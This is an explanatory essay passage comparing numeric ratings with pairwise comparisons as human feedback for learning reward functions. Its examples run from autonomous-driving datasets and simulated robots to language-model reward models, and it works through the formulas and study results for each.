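All these driving results came from simple simulators with hand-written features. Many recent driving models are neural networks that turn camera images into a planned trajectory for the next few seconds. Engineers first train them to imitate recorded drivers, then improve them with other kinds of feedback. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) survey this second stage in *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. They write that comparisons are "easier to obtain in practice", but they don't name the alternative or cite a measurement.

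The robotaxi company Waymo chose to collect scores. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes its dataset of 4,021 recordings of unusual events on real roads, such as a cyclist losing control or a flock of birds in the way. Trained raters scored three possible trajectories in each of the 479 validation scenes and 1,505 test scenes, nearly 6,000 scores in total. The validation scores are public, but Waymo held back the test scores for a competition.

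A rater first watches the whole 20-second recording and finds the earliest moment when the critical event is visible. Software proposes up to 64 trajectories for the next five seconds and reduces them to a varied set, usually of fewer than 12. The rater picks three of these, at least one of which must be a good response to the event. Each trajectory starts with 10 points, and the rater makes deductions:

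- 2 points for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time
- 1 point for unnecessary braking or inefficient driving

Raters add up the deductions and may subtract more when several faults occur together. A car that reacts late and then brakes too much therefore gets a 7.

These instructions give the numbers a shared meaning, which should reduce differences in how harshly raters score. But the numbers no longer directly measure how much anyone prefers one trajectory to another. The basic deductions take off 2 points for a near miss, the same as for needless braking and a needless lane change combined, though few passengers would consider those equally bad.

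Raters also see all three trajectories together, as Hsee's participants saw both dictionaries, so they don't score each one in isolation. They can check each trajectory against what other road users did next, which a driver at the time couldn't know. Xu, Lin and colleagues don't report how often two raters agree.

### From three scores to a measure of driving

Waymo needed a way to evaluate trajectories that no rater had seen. The usual measure is the distance from what the recorded driver did, but this penalizes a model for choosing a different but equally good response. Another approach checks the trajectory against fixed rules, but this requires the position of everything on the road, which is hard to determine for a flock of birds. Xu, Lin and colleagues give these reasons for using human judgments. They don't argue that scores are better than comparisons, though a score is convenient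 because it can also be applied to similar trajectories.

Their Rater Feedback Score does this by checking how close a model's trajectory comes to the three rated ones after 3 and 5 seconds. At 3 seconds and normal road speeds, the model gets a trajectory's full score if it is within 1 metre sideways and 4 metres along the road. Beyond that, the score is

rating × 0.1^(d − 1),

where d is the deviation divided by the allowed distance. If a trajectory has a rating of 10 and the model misses the allowed distance by 20%, it gets 6.3. The measure uses the best match among the three trajectories, averages the results for the two times, and raises anything below 4 to 4. A model that copies a dangerous trajectory with a rating of 2 therefore gets the same score as one that does something no rater considered.

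Across 19 competition entries, the Rater Feedback Score correlated only mildly with distance from the recorded driver. Poutine, the best entry described in the paper, scored 7.99 after training with this score as its reward. A similar model trained with distance from the recorded driver as its reward scored 7.56. The two models' training data also differed, so the reward may explain only part of the gap. Nobody drove the planned trajectories, and the other road users in the recordings couldn't react to them.

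### Comparing trajectories instead

In *DriveCritic*, Song, Li and colleagues (2025) chose pairwise comparison because there is no widely accepted way to grade small trade-offs, such as leaving the lane slightly to pass a stopped vehicle. They also object that nobody outside Waymo could know how a 7 differs from an 8. Waymo's paper, published the same month, lists the scoring deductions, which partly addresses that objection.

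Their dataset has 5,730 pairs of trajectories in scenes recorded on real roads. Each pair contains the human driver's trajectory and an alternative, selected so that a standard set of driving rules was likely to favour the wrong one. One of the researchers judged all 1,166 test pairs and discarded any that were too ambiguous. The other 4,564 pairs have no human labels. For some, the researchers assumed that the human driver's trajectory was better, and for the rest they used the answers of the language model GPT-5, which had matched the researcher's judgments on 82% of test pairs of the same kind.

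The researchers then trained a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, to make these choices. Its choices matched the researcher's on 76% of the test pairs, compared with 41% for the driving rules. However, the researcher preferred the human driver's trajectory in 912 of the 1,166 pairs, so always picking that trajectory would have matched 78% of the judgments. The model couldn't simply do this because it wasn't told which trajectory was the human's. Swapping the order of the two trajectories changed its choice in 18% of cases. Song and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure agreement between human judges.

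### Asking whether a drive was reasonable

A comparison can't show whether the better of two drives is acceptable. For *DriveJudge*, Sun, Xie and colleagues (2026) had annotators watch recordings of human driving on real roads and answer yes or no to a single question: "Does the driving behavior follow reasonable driving practices under the current scene context?" The team selected recordings in which the driver had broken or performed poorly on a standard rule. It labelled 10,732 segments and cut them into 33,577 two-second windows, of which 15% count as failures.

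Sun and colleagues argue that a judge trained only to compare drives is hard to use as a reward function when there are many candidates, because it doesn't score each drive. They also distrust scores taken directly from a vision-language model, because these models judge exact distances poorly. In DriveJudge, the model only identifies which driving rules apply in a scene, and ordinary software calculates how well the car followed them. If people call a drive reasonable although it broke a rule, the model learns that the rule didn't apply there. For example, lane keeping may not matter when a car has to go around roadworks.

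The team then trained the model further on Song's pairs, which raised a small version of DriveJudge's agreement with the human choice from 58.8% to 80.6% on a filtered set of test pairs. When the team skipped the yes-or-no stage and trained on the pairs alone, agreement stayed at about 56%. The two kinds of judgment therefore worked well together, although no person had checked the labels on most of the training pairs. A larger version reached 82.8%.

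### Turning scores into pairs

Waymo's scores can also supply pairs, because three scored trajectories yield three comparisons. Xu, Jerfel and colleagues (2026), in *VL-DPO*, used such pairs to fine-tune a driving model by direct preference optimization. This method raises the probability of the preferred trajectory relative to the rejected one. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, with the utility of a trajectory y set to

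β ln(π(y) / π₀(y)),

where π(y) is the probability that the model assigns to the trajectory, π₀(y) is the probability before fine-tuning, and β controls how far the model can move from its starting point. This way, the engineer doesn't have to train a separate reward function.

The researchers also replaced the human judgments with those of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a vision-language model. For each scene, Gemini picked the best of 12 trajectories that the driving model had produced, which gave 11 pairs.

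| Training | Rater Feedback Score | Average distance from preferred trajectory |
|---|---|---|
| Original driving model | 7.29 | 3.11 m |
| Imitating the trajectory with the highest human score | 7.84 | 3.08 m |
| The same, plus pairs from human scores | 8.01 | 2.67 m |
| The same, plus pairs from Gemini | 8.16 | 2.88 m |

Gemini's pairs led to a higher Rater Feedback Score, while the human pairs brought the model closer to the trajectory people had scored highest. Xu, Jerfel and colleagues attribute the higher score to the larger number of pairs and to noise in the human ones. But the two sets also contained different trajectories, so the experiment can't show whether Gemini's judgments were better than the raters'. Most of the rise in the score came from imitating the highest-scored trajectory, and most of the reduction in distance to it came from adding the pairs.

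Yang and colleagues describe how other developers also produce pairs without asking anyone to compare, deriving them from safety rules or from moments when a human driver took over. The 2025 paper *Learning Personalized Driving Styles via Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* mentions an earlier reward model for lane changes that learned from pairs of trajectory segments.

None of these driving projects had the same raters both score and compare the same drives. Comparisons derived from scores can't replace direct ones, because errors in the scores carry over. Carterette's assessors, for instance, agreed less often on comparisons derived from their grades than on direct ones. Waymo's raters already see three trajectories side by side, so the company could ask some of them to rank the three instead of scoring them, and check whether the rankers or the scorers agree more often among themselves.

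## Comparing and scoring clips of simulated robots

Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment, prefers comparisons because his rating of an AI system's action would depend on what the system is capable of and what else it could have done. In Arbital's *Optimizing with comparisons*, he imagines having to rate an action between 0 and 1, and writes that this "feels really hard". For example, a robot that staggers two steps forward has done well if it could barely stand an hour ago, but badly if it can run. The rater is in much the same position as Hsee's buyers, who couldn't tell whether 10,000 entries was a lot for a dictionary.

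Christiano adds that a learning system can make small improvements only if the ratings reflect them. The rater would have to give slightly different scores to slightly different actions, and do so consistently enough for the differences to be meaningful. He expects comparisons to help most early in training, when everything the system does is bad. He is reasoning about what rating would be like, not reporting experimental results.

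He also suggests using a two-player game when comparisons form a cycle. Each player picks an action, the person says which is better, and the system looks for a strategy that no opponent can beat on average. For the passenger who prefers drive A to B, B to C and C to A, that strategy is to pick each drive a third of the time. The Bradley–Terry model gives the three drives equal utility, so a system that maximizes utility could settle on any one of them.

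### Learning from pairs of clips

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used comparisons to train simulated robots and programs that play Atari video games. A neural network learned the reward function from the robot's measurements or the pixels on the screen, whereas the reward function for Sadigh's car had five hand-written features.

Three processes run at the same time:

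- A policy, which is a network that chooses each action, practises the task. A reinforcement learning program adjusts it to earn as much predicted reward as possible.
- The system picks pairs of clips from this practice, each one to two seconds long, and shows them to a person. The person picks the better clip, calls them equal, or answers "can't tell", in which case the system discards the pair.
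- The reward network learns from all the answers so far.

The reward network gives a number to each moment of a clip, and the clip's utility is the sum of these numbers. The Bradley–Terry model then predicts which clip the person will pick.

Training adjusts the network to minimize the cross-entropy loss, which for each pair is

loss = −μ₁ ln P(clip 1 over clip 2) − μ₂ ln P(clip 2 over clip 1).

If the person picks clip 1, μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0. If they call the clips equal, μ₁ and μ₂ are both 0.5. Suppose the network gives clip 1 a total of 3 and clip 2 a total of 2. It then predicts a 73% probability that the person will pick clip 1. The loss is 0.31 if they pick clip 1, 1.31 if they pick clip 2, and 0.81 if they call the clips equal.

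Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. When someone mistakenly picks the clip whose total is lower by 10, this assumption reduces the loss from 10 to about 3, so a single mistake has less effect on training.

### An hour of answers

The people comparing clips were mostly contractors, who took three to five seconds per pair. They made 700 comparisons for each robot task and 5,500 for each Atari game, so each task or game took between half an hour and five hours of their time.

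On all eight robot tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match a policy trained on the true reward. Human answers were between half as efficient and just as efficient as answers a program calculated from the true reward. On one task, teaching a four-legged robot to move, human answers worked better, apparently because the instructions told people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright. But each result with human answers comes from a single run, and one of the researchers gave the answers for two of the eight tasks.

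The Atari results were more mixed. In the racing game Enduro, people rewarded any progress towards passing other cars, and the policy trained on their answers did better than one trained by a similar method on the game's own reward. In Qbert, the policy trained on human answers never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

The researchers also taught a one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons in less than an hour. This better shows what the method is for, because no ready-made reward function for backflips existed. The contractors' tasks, in contrast, had a set goal. For the one-legged robot, they were told to prefer the clip in which it moved further right and to use height as a tiebreaker. Those experiments measured how well people can convey a given goal rather than what they like.

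The timing of the questions also mattered. When the reward network learned only from comparisons made at the start of training, the policy for Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and it kept up the same volley indefinitely. Choosing pairs on which several copies of the reward network disagreed helped less reliably, and on some tasks it worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

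### Scores from the true reward

Christiano and colleagues say they used comparisons mainly because people compared clips much more consistently than they scored them, especially in the robot tasks. They also say that people found comparisons easier to provide "in some domains". But they report no measurements of ease or consistency.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" also describes a version of the reward network trained on scores, which came from a program rather than people. The program supplied the true total reward for each clip, and the network learned to predict it by minimizing the squared error. In the simulated robot tasks, this worked much worse than learning from comparisons. In the Atari games, the two methods performed differently, but neither was consistently better.

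Since the scores were perfect, their failure in the robot tasks can't be due to people's difficulty with scoring. Christiano and colleagues think the scores probably failed because the rewards varied greatly in size, which made the totals hard to predict. In the Atari games, they avoided this problem by limiting each reward to between −1 and 1. Ratings from 1 to 10 also have a limited range, so the robot result is weak evidence against training on human ratings.

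### Feedback that depends on the learner's skill

Several earlier systems learned from scores or from signals for "good" and "bad". In TAMER, which Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced in 2009, a trainer watches the learner and gives feedback as it acts. TAMER treats each signal as an example of the reward for what the learner has just done, then chooses the action with the highest predicted reward. People react 0.2 to 0.8 seconds late, so when the learner acts quickly, TAMER spreads each signal over the learner's recent actions.

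TAMER assumes that feedback on an action doesn't depend on how skilled the learner is. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested this by having online workers train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. They told each worker that the dog was bad, alright or good at the task, and it behaved that way for two rounds. In the third round, every dog took the "alright" route, which avoids the green squares but isn't the shortest. The workers judged each step on a slider from −50, for punishment, to 50, for praise.

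| Dog's behaviour in the first two rounds | Mean feedback on the first step of round three | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Bad: walks through the green squares | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright: avoids them by a detour | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good: takes the shortest allowed route | −10.8 | −18 |

People who had seen a bad dog tended to praise the same step that the others tended to punish. This is direct evidence for Christiano's worry about ratings. But the feedback didn't simply measure improvement, because people who had seen a good dog get worse were no harsher than people who had seen an alright dog stay the same.

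MacGlashan and colleagues propose that feedback resembles what reinforcement learning calls the advantage of an action:

advantage = value of taking this action now − value of the learner's usual behaviour.

Suppose three actions are worth 1, 2 and 3. While the learner nearly always takes the worst one, the middle action has an advantage of about 1, so the trainer praises it. Its advantage falls to about −1 once the learner nearly always takes the best one, and the trainer then scolds the learner for the same action. An engineer who stored both signals as ratings of that action would get an average near zero, although each made sense when the trainer gave it.

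Their system, COACH, makes an action more likely after positive feedback and less likely after negative feedback, without learning a reward function. One of the researchers used it to teach a small wheeled robot five behaviours, such as following a ball, in less than two minutes each. TAMER learned only the three simplest and tended to forget what it had learned. In one test, the trainer rewarded the robot many times in quick succession for staying near a ball. A single, weaker reward for staying then lowered TAMER's estimate of how good staying was, and the robot drove off.

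*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extended COACH to Minecraft, where it learned from raw pixels. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021), Shah, Halpern and colleagues found that COACH can behave sub-optimally whether trainers mean their feedback as reward, advantage or the policy they want. They proved that a modified version converges in all three cases.

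### Rating one clip at a time

*Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (White, Wu and colleagues, 2023) argues for ratings on the grounds that comparisons provide too little information and can't show that both clips are bad. A person watches one clip and puts it in a class, such as "bad", "ok" or "good". A network learns a reward function that explains these ratings, and a policy can then be trained with it, as in the 2017 study.

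The method adds up the predicted rewards in each clip and rescales the totals so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. If R is a clip's rescaled total and class i runs from Bᵢ to Bᵢ₊₁, the probability of that class is proportional to

exp(−k(R − Bᵢ)(R − Bᵢ₊₁)),

where k reflects how consistent the ratings are. With only two classes and a boundary at B, this simplifies to

P(good) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(R − B))).

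This is the Bradley–Terry formula for comparing the clip with an imaginary borderline clip. If k is 10, R is 0.7 and B is 0.5, the person calls the clip good 88% of the time.

The boundaries depend on how often the person uses each class. If someone calls 30 of 100 clips bad, the boundary lies between the 30th and 31st lowest totals. A harsh rater therefore gets a higher boundary, which helps correct for harshness. But rescaling also discards some of the information that White and colleagues wanted from ratings, because the best clip gets a 1 even if all the clips are terrible.

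### Thirty minutes in each format

White and colleagues recruited 20 people with no experience of the simulated robots. Each person trained one robot twice, once with 30 minutes of ratings and once with 30 minutes of comparisons, in random order. The first two rows of the table below give the speeds, and the last row follows from the number of clips in each question.

| Measure | Comparing | Rating |
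|---|---|---|
| Answers per minute | 8.7 | 14.0 |
| Average time per answer | 6.9 seconds | 4.3 seconds |
| Clips judged per minute | 17.4 | 14.0 |

People gave fewer answers when comparing clips than when rating them, but they judged more clips because each comparison covered two. The difference in speed was largest for Cheetah, a running robot, where a comparison took more than twice as long as a rating. White and colleagues attribute this mainly to pairs of very similar clips. Choosing easier pairs, as Bıyık and colleagues did for driving, might have reduced the gap.

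Participants found comparing clips more demanding and discouraging than rating them, and thought they had done the task better with ratings. Yet they liked the two formats equally. One participant preferred comparing because it was more challenging.

These results contradict the general claim that comparing is easier than scoring, but raters could only label each clip good or bad. That is much simpler than scoring a clip from 1 to 10, and it provides at most one bit of information. The study therefore doesn't test the finer ratings that White and colleagues say would provide more.

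Robots trained with ratings performed about as well as those trained with comparisons in Cheetah, and as well or better in a swimming task. Only seven people trained each robot. Ratings looked clearly better when White and colleagues counted only the three most successful people, but choosing people by their results makes that comparison less convincing. In a third task, robots learned to do backflips with both formats, and the researchers thought the backflip learned from ratings looked better.

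To find out how many classes people can use, one of the researchers trained Cheetah with two to eight classes, three times each. Three to seven classes worked better than two or eight, so the main study used one of the two worst settings. The result roughly fits the limit of six or seven levels in Miller's review, though it comes from one person.

### Later methods for ratings

*Human-Inspired Multi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses ratings both to learn a reward function and to guide the policy. It steers the policy away from low-rated behaviour more strongly than from high-rated behaviour.

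Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, introduce R4, a method that uses only the order of the rating classes. R4 takes one clip from each class, ranks the clips by the total reward a network predicts for them, and compares the ranks with the ratings. If three clips have ratings of 1, 2 and 0 but ranks of 0, 2 and 1, the loss is the average squared difference, (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or about 0.67. R4 uses a smooth version of the ranks so that small changes in the network produce small changes in the loss.

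R4 turns a person's numeric ratings into ordinal data. It doesn't require clips in the same class to have similar rewards, and it doesn't need class boundaries, but it also doesn't use how far apart the classes are.

R4 learned faster than White's method and three methods based on comparisons in three of six simulated tasks, and reached higher final rewards in four. Every method received the same number of answers, although each comparison covered two clips. A program calculated all the answers from the true reward, so the result compares the learning methods but doesn't show what people find easy. The program also used finer classes for poor behaviour early in training and merged them later, which is one way to deal with Christiano's problem of distinguishing between bad actions.

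Kharyal and colleagues then asked eight people to rate 100 clips in one or both of two tasks. People could choose how many classes to use, and ended up with between 4 and 12. R4 learned better from their ratings than White's method did. They reported an average workload of 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7, so they didn't find rating hard even with more than two classes. But nobody in the study compared clips, so it doesn't show whether rating is easier than comparing.

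People often gave different ratings to clips with similar true rewards. Kharyal and colleagues see this as evidence that human ratings can capture preferences the true reward leaves out, but inconsistent scoring would produce the same pattern.

### Six kinds of simulated feedback

In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) compared six kinds of program-generated feedback in ten simulated environments, including walking robots and motorway driving.

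| Feedback | How the program produced it |
|---|---|
| Ratings from 1 to 10 | Divided the range of clip rewards into ten equal intervals |
| Comparisons | Picked the clip with more reward and left out close pairs |
| Demonstrations | Recorded an expert policy |
| Corrections | Replaced a clip with a better one by an expert policy |
| Descriptions | Gave the average reward for a group of similar situations and actions |
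| Comparisons of descriptions | Picked the group with the higher average reward |

When the feedback was free of errors, several kinds worked well, and descriptions and comparisons of descriptions generally worked best. But these two gave the learning system averages of the true reward over thousands of groups, which no person could calculate. In some environments, every kind of feedback led to much worse behaviour than the true reward did.

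Metz and colleagues also tested feedback with errors. To treat all six kinds of feedback consistently, they added errors to the underlying rewards and then derived the feedback from the altered rewards. For comparisons, this assumes that people score each clip in their heads, which the seven Mechanical Turk tasks suggest they don't do. The simulations therefore leave out the lower noise that might be the main advantage of comparisons with real people. Metz and colleagues encourage studies with people to find realistic levels of error.

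### What people compare in two clips

All these reward-learning methods assume that people judge a clip by the total reward in it. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people instead judge how far a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. They call this shortfall regret. When actions have predictable results,

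regret = best total possible from the start − (total in the clip + best total possible from the end).

Suppose a delivery van loses 1 point for every step until it reaches its destination. Two clips start with the van six steps away, where the best possible total is −6. In clip A, the van takes two steps towards the destination, and in clip B it takes two steps away.

| Clip | Total in the clip | Best total possible from the end | Regret |
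|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2 | −4 | −6 − (−2 − 4) = 0 |
| B | −2 | −8 | −6 − (−2 − 8) = 4 |

If people compare totals, they should pick each clip half the time. If they compare regret, with the difference in regret used in the Bradley–Terry formula, they should pick A 98% of the time. Most people would surely pick A. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* gives a similar pair and examines what happens when engineers treat preferences based on regret as if they were based on totals.

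Assuming that people choose between clips by total reward alone could be dangerous in driving. Knox and colleagues describe one clip in which a car speeds towards a wall but hasn't hit it yet, and another in which a car escapes a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher total because only the scrape incurs a penalty. If people preferred the second clip, a reward function fitted to their choices under this assumption would have to treat the scrape as better than driving towards the wall unharmed.

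Comparisons based on regret can also reveal something about the zero point of the reward. If the van gained 1 point per step instead of losing 1, it would do best never to arrive. Clips A and B would still have equal totals, so people who compared totals would give the same answers under both reward functions, but people who compared regret would answer differently because the best behaviour would have changed. Christiano and colleagues avoided this problem by giving their tasks a fixed length, though the reason they gave was that an early ending would reveal information about the task.

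### Testing the two explanations

Knox and colleagues taught online workers to play a delivery game on a grid of 100 squares, with rewards in dollars, and then asked them to compare short clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the game, the researchers were left with 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

They measured how well each explanation predicted people's answers, using the same loss as Christiano and colleagues. The loss was 0.69 for guessing, 0.62 for totals and 0.57 for regret, which correspond to typical probabilities of 50%, 54% and 57% for the answers people gave. Regret did better than totals, but neither predicted individual choices well. Among pairs with the same difference in totals, people tended to prefer the clip that left the van better placed, which totals alone can't explain.

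Reward functions based on regret led to near-perfect deliveries more often than the other kind when learned from small samples of these preferences, but both kinds did well with large samples. Workers couldn't always identify the best route in the game, so regret can be useful even when people judge it imperfectly. But using regret assumes that people can usually recognize good behaviour, and they may not be able to in tasks they don't understand.

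The same objection applies to ratings, because White's method and R4 also use a clip's total reward to explain its rating. Someone who calls a clip "bad" may mean that the robot could have done much better, even if nothing bad happened in it.

How people judge clips also depends on what the experimenter tells them. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to steer people towards comparing clips by either total reward or regret. Showing people the relevant number for each clip worked well, but requires the engineer to know the reward function already. Training people to use either measure also worked, but in a follow-up where they had to apply the training to a new task, it failed for one measure, perhaps because they were tired. Changing only the wording of the question had a significant effect in some cases.

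Christiano and colleagues told their contractors to choose the clip in which "better things happen" and to judge only what they saw. For the Atari games, they added that it didn't matter how the player got into its situation. These instructions probably made the contractors more likely to compare totals, so their answers may have fitted the 2017 method better than the delivery workers' answers would have.

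## Strength of preference in judgments of language model answers

Developers of language models use both formats on a large scale. They usually follow the method that Christiano and colleagues used for robots, except that people judge a language model's answers instead of clips. They call the network that learns the rewards a reward model. But answers to most requests have no true reward, so developers have little to check the judgments against.

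### The same answers, rated and compared

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected ratings and comparisons of the same answers to find out whether the format matters. Alpaca-7B, a small language model, wrote five answers to each of 5,200 requests. GPT-3.5-Turbo, a stronger model from OpenAI, scored each answer on its own from 1 to 7. Separately, it picked the better answer in each pair or called the two equal. People did the same for a smaller sample of 1,000 answers and 500 pairs, each judged four times.

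The researchers then turned the ratings into comparisons, counting equal scores as a tie. The result differed from the direct comparison for 59% of the pairs that people judged and 58% of the pairs that GPT-3.5-Turbo judged.

| Result for a pair of answers | People | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| A tie in both formats | 13% | 28% |
| The same winner in both formats | 27% | 14% |
| A tie in one format and a winner in the other | 45% | 49% |
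| Opposite winners | 14% | 9% |

Most of the differences between people's ratings and their comparisons involve ties. Ties were especially common in the ratings, where about 80% of answers scored 5, 6 or 7. The two formats produced opposite winners for only 14% of pairs. But when both produced a winner, they agreed only 66% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

Ordinary disagreement between people may explain much of the mismatch between ratings and comparisons. Bansal and colleagues found that one person's comparison matched the majority of three others 62.7% of the time, counting half a match when only one side called a tie. Ratings and comparisons matched about 63% of the time when counted the same way, so changing the format made no more difference than changing the judge. Disagreement between judges doesn't affect GPT-3.5-Turbo's judgments, because one model gave them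 all, but it called nearly half the pairs equal.

Whether people compare answers or rate them may still change what they pay attention to. In one example, people who compared two answers preferred the denser one and found the other dull. People who rated the answers marked the dense one down for not following the instructions.

Bansal and colleagues then trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its comparisons. Dropping the ties left roughly 25,000 comparisons, about as many as there were ratings. For each of 553 new requests, Alpaca-7B generated 64 answers, and each reward model picked the one it scored highest. People judged these answers against those of an older OpenAI model, DaVinci-003, once by comparing and once by rating.

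| How the answer was picked | Wins when people compared | Gain over random when people compared | Gain over random when people rated |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 33.9% | – | – |
| Reward model trained on ratings | 39.2% | 5.3 points | 5.0 points |
| Reward model trained on comparisons | 45.1% | 11.2 points | 4.3 points |

Bansal and colleagues conclude that each way of testing favours the reward model trained in the same format, and they saw a similar pattern with GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge. The human results support this only for the comparison test, where the reward model trained on comparisons did better. In the rating test, the two reward models did about equally well. The gap there, shown in the last column, is 0.7 points and could easily be chance, since each win rate has a margin of error of about 4 points.

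### What an order leaves out

Analysts often convert ratings into wins and losses before fitting a model. Chen, Chakraborty and Bhadra (2026), in *Covariate-dependent Joint Modeling of Multivariate Ordinal Preferences*, explain that this discards the size of each win. If three items score 0, 5 and 4, the item with a 5 beats both of the others, and the two wins look the same although one was by 5 points and the other by 1. Their examples of rating data include HelpSteer, in which people rated language model answers for qualities such as helpfulness and verbosity.

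Developers also discard strength of preference that people have reported. When Meta collected comparisons for its Llama 3 models, people graded the preferred answer "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "marginally better". According to *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024), Meta then treated the top two grades as the same and discarded the pairs with the other two.

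Liu and colleagues keep every grade by turning it into a number Z between 0 and 1. They use the same loss as Christiano and colleagues, who allowed only 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a defeat. If "slightly better" has a Z of 0.75, the loss is smallest when answer A's reward is higher than the other answer's by ln 3, or about 1.1. If Z is 1, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, finer grades produced more accurate reward models, and including some ties helped too.

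Liu and colleagues suggest giving the grades a fixed meaning by telling people that "slightly better" means 75% of the population would prefer the answer. But a grade defined this way measures how many people prefer an answer rather than how strongly they prefer it. If two answers differed only in an obvious spelling mistake, the one without it would get the highest grade, because almost everyone would prefer it.

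Strength of preference matters when a developer has to choose between improvements. Suppose the developer can release only one of two models. Model A corrects a dangerous error in an answer about medicine, while model B improves the style of two other answers. The table shows what each improvement might be worth to a medical clinic and to an advertising agency.

| Request | Better answer | Value to the clinic | Value to the agency |
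|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | Model A | 100 | 1 |
| A birthday message | Model B | 0.2 | 2 |
| A product description | Model B | 0.2 | 2 |

The clinic should choose model A, which is better by 99.6 in total, and the agency should choose model B, which is better by 3. Yet the clinic and the agency would give the same answer to every comparison, preferring B in two and A in one.

### The impossibility argument

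In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove that a training method that uses only comparisons cannot always produce the model a developer wants. They consider two developers who agree on the better answer to every request but want different models because they give the requests different importance. The method receives identical data from both developers, so it must produce the same model for both, and that model is wrong for at least one of them. More comparisons wouldn't help, because the developers would agree on those as well.

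The problem arises only if improving some answers means giving up improvements to others. If a model could fix all three answers in the table, both developers would want it. To see whether real training involves such trade-offs, Whitfill and Slocum tracked the loss on 100 held-out pairs while they trained a model by direct preference optimization, the method that VL-DPO used for driving. The average loss fell, but the loss on 27% of the pairs ended higher than it started.

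Their argument assumes that the preferences belong to one developer, so nobody has to weigh one person's interests against another's. It also assumes that the value of improving one answer doesn't depend on the model's other answers, which is why the values in the table can be added.

The proof also covers only comparisons between two answers to the same request. If the clinic and the agency compared the two whole models instead, a single comparison from each would show that they prefer different models. So the theorem doesn't rule out every use of comparisons. But Whitfill and Slocum point out that someone might need weeks to decide which of two real models they prefer.

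### Asking what a better answer is worth

Whitfill and Slocum's solution is to ask people for their willingness to pay: the most they would spend to get the better answer instead of the worse one. Like the slider for robot trajectories, this measures the difference between two options, but an amount of money has no upper end. The reward model then minimizes

(r(A) − r(B) − w)²,

where r is the reward of each answer and w is the amount for getting A instead of B. If w is 5, the ideal gap between the rewards is 5, and a larger gap is as bad as a smaller one.

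They prove that this leads to the best possible model, given accurate amounts for every possible pair. The proof assumes that $5 is worth exactly five times as much as $1. In the gambling experiments, people's prices gave too much weight to the amounts they could win, but few answers from a language model contain an amount of money that could distort the price in this way.

Five people judged more than 25,000 pairs of answers for the resulting dataset, CardinalPrefs. One of them gave 6.34 for a proper answer to a question about data structures over an alternative that was only the spreadsheet error "#NAME?". Another pair, two acceptable explanations of "nuclear family", got 0.13. Some amounts were multiples of a reference improvement rather than money. Nobody paid, though Whitfill and Slocum cite evidence that hypothetical and real payments don't differ greatly.

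The judges reported that each judgment took only about 6% to 10% longer when they also named an amount, presumably because reading the answers took most of the time. Several people judged each pair in a small set, and their judgments matched about 67% of the time.

People differ in how readily they name large amounts, much as raters differ in harshness. Whitfill and Slocum correct for this by dividing each person's amounts by their standard deviation, but this also removes real differences if one person's pairs happened to be more important than another's.

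### Training on the amounts

Whitfill and Slocum adapted direct preference optimization to use the amounts and compared it with the ordinary version in three experiments. In the smallest, people judged two models that differed on only three requests. They compared the answers, named an amount for each difference, and then said which model they preferred overall. Training on the amounts favoured the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for training on the comparisons.

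The two methods disagreed in only 48 cases. In those cases, the amounts were right 92% of the time and the comparisons 33%. This is the most direct evidence for the argument, but it has two weaknesses. The same people gave the amounts and the final verdict, so they may have tried to be consistent. The researchers also piloted several versions of the experiment and expanded the one that looked promising.

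In a simulation where a program supplied the exact difference in reward between the two answers in each pair, training on the differences produced answers with 50% higher average reward than training on wins and losses. People's estimates of these differences contain errors, so the gain from training on them is probably smaller. The last experiment used CardinalPrefs to train a small language model.

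| Measure | Trained on comparisons | Trained on amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer ranked higher | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, with each pair weighted by its amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Preferred answer ranked higher, differences of substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Preferred answer ranked higher, differences of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins on Arena-Hard, a test against GPT-4 | 3.8% | 5.9% |

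One would expect this pattern if the amounts direct training towards important faults and away from style. But both models ranked the pairs barely better than chance, and Whitfill and Slocum give no margins of error for these figures. The results also changed a lot with the setting that controls how far training can move the model from its starting point. With a low value, the model trained on amounts ranked 65% of pairs correctly and the other model 50%. With a high value, both ranked 34% correctly.

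### Reading strength from disagreement

One reply to the impossibility argument is that comparisons do contain some information about strength. The Bradley–Terry model estimates strength from how often people contradict each other, while the proof assumes that they never do. This works if judges share the same tastes and make errors of the same size on every pair. Whitfill and Slocum object that most datasets contain only one comparison of each pair, but a reward model can learn from many similar pairs instead of repeated judgments of the same one.

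A better objection is that errors vary in size from pair to pair. An obvious spelling mistake can look as serious as dangerous medical advice if nearly everyone rejects both.

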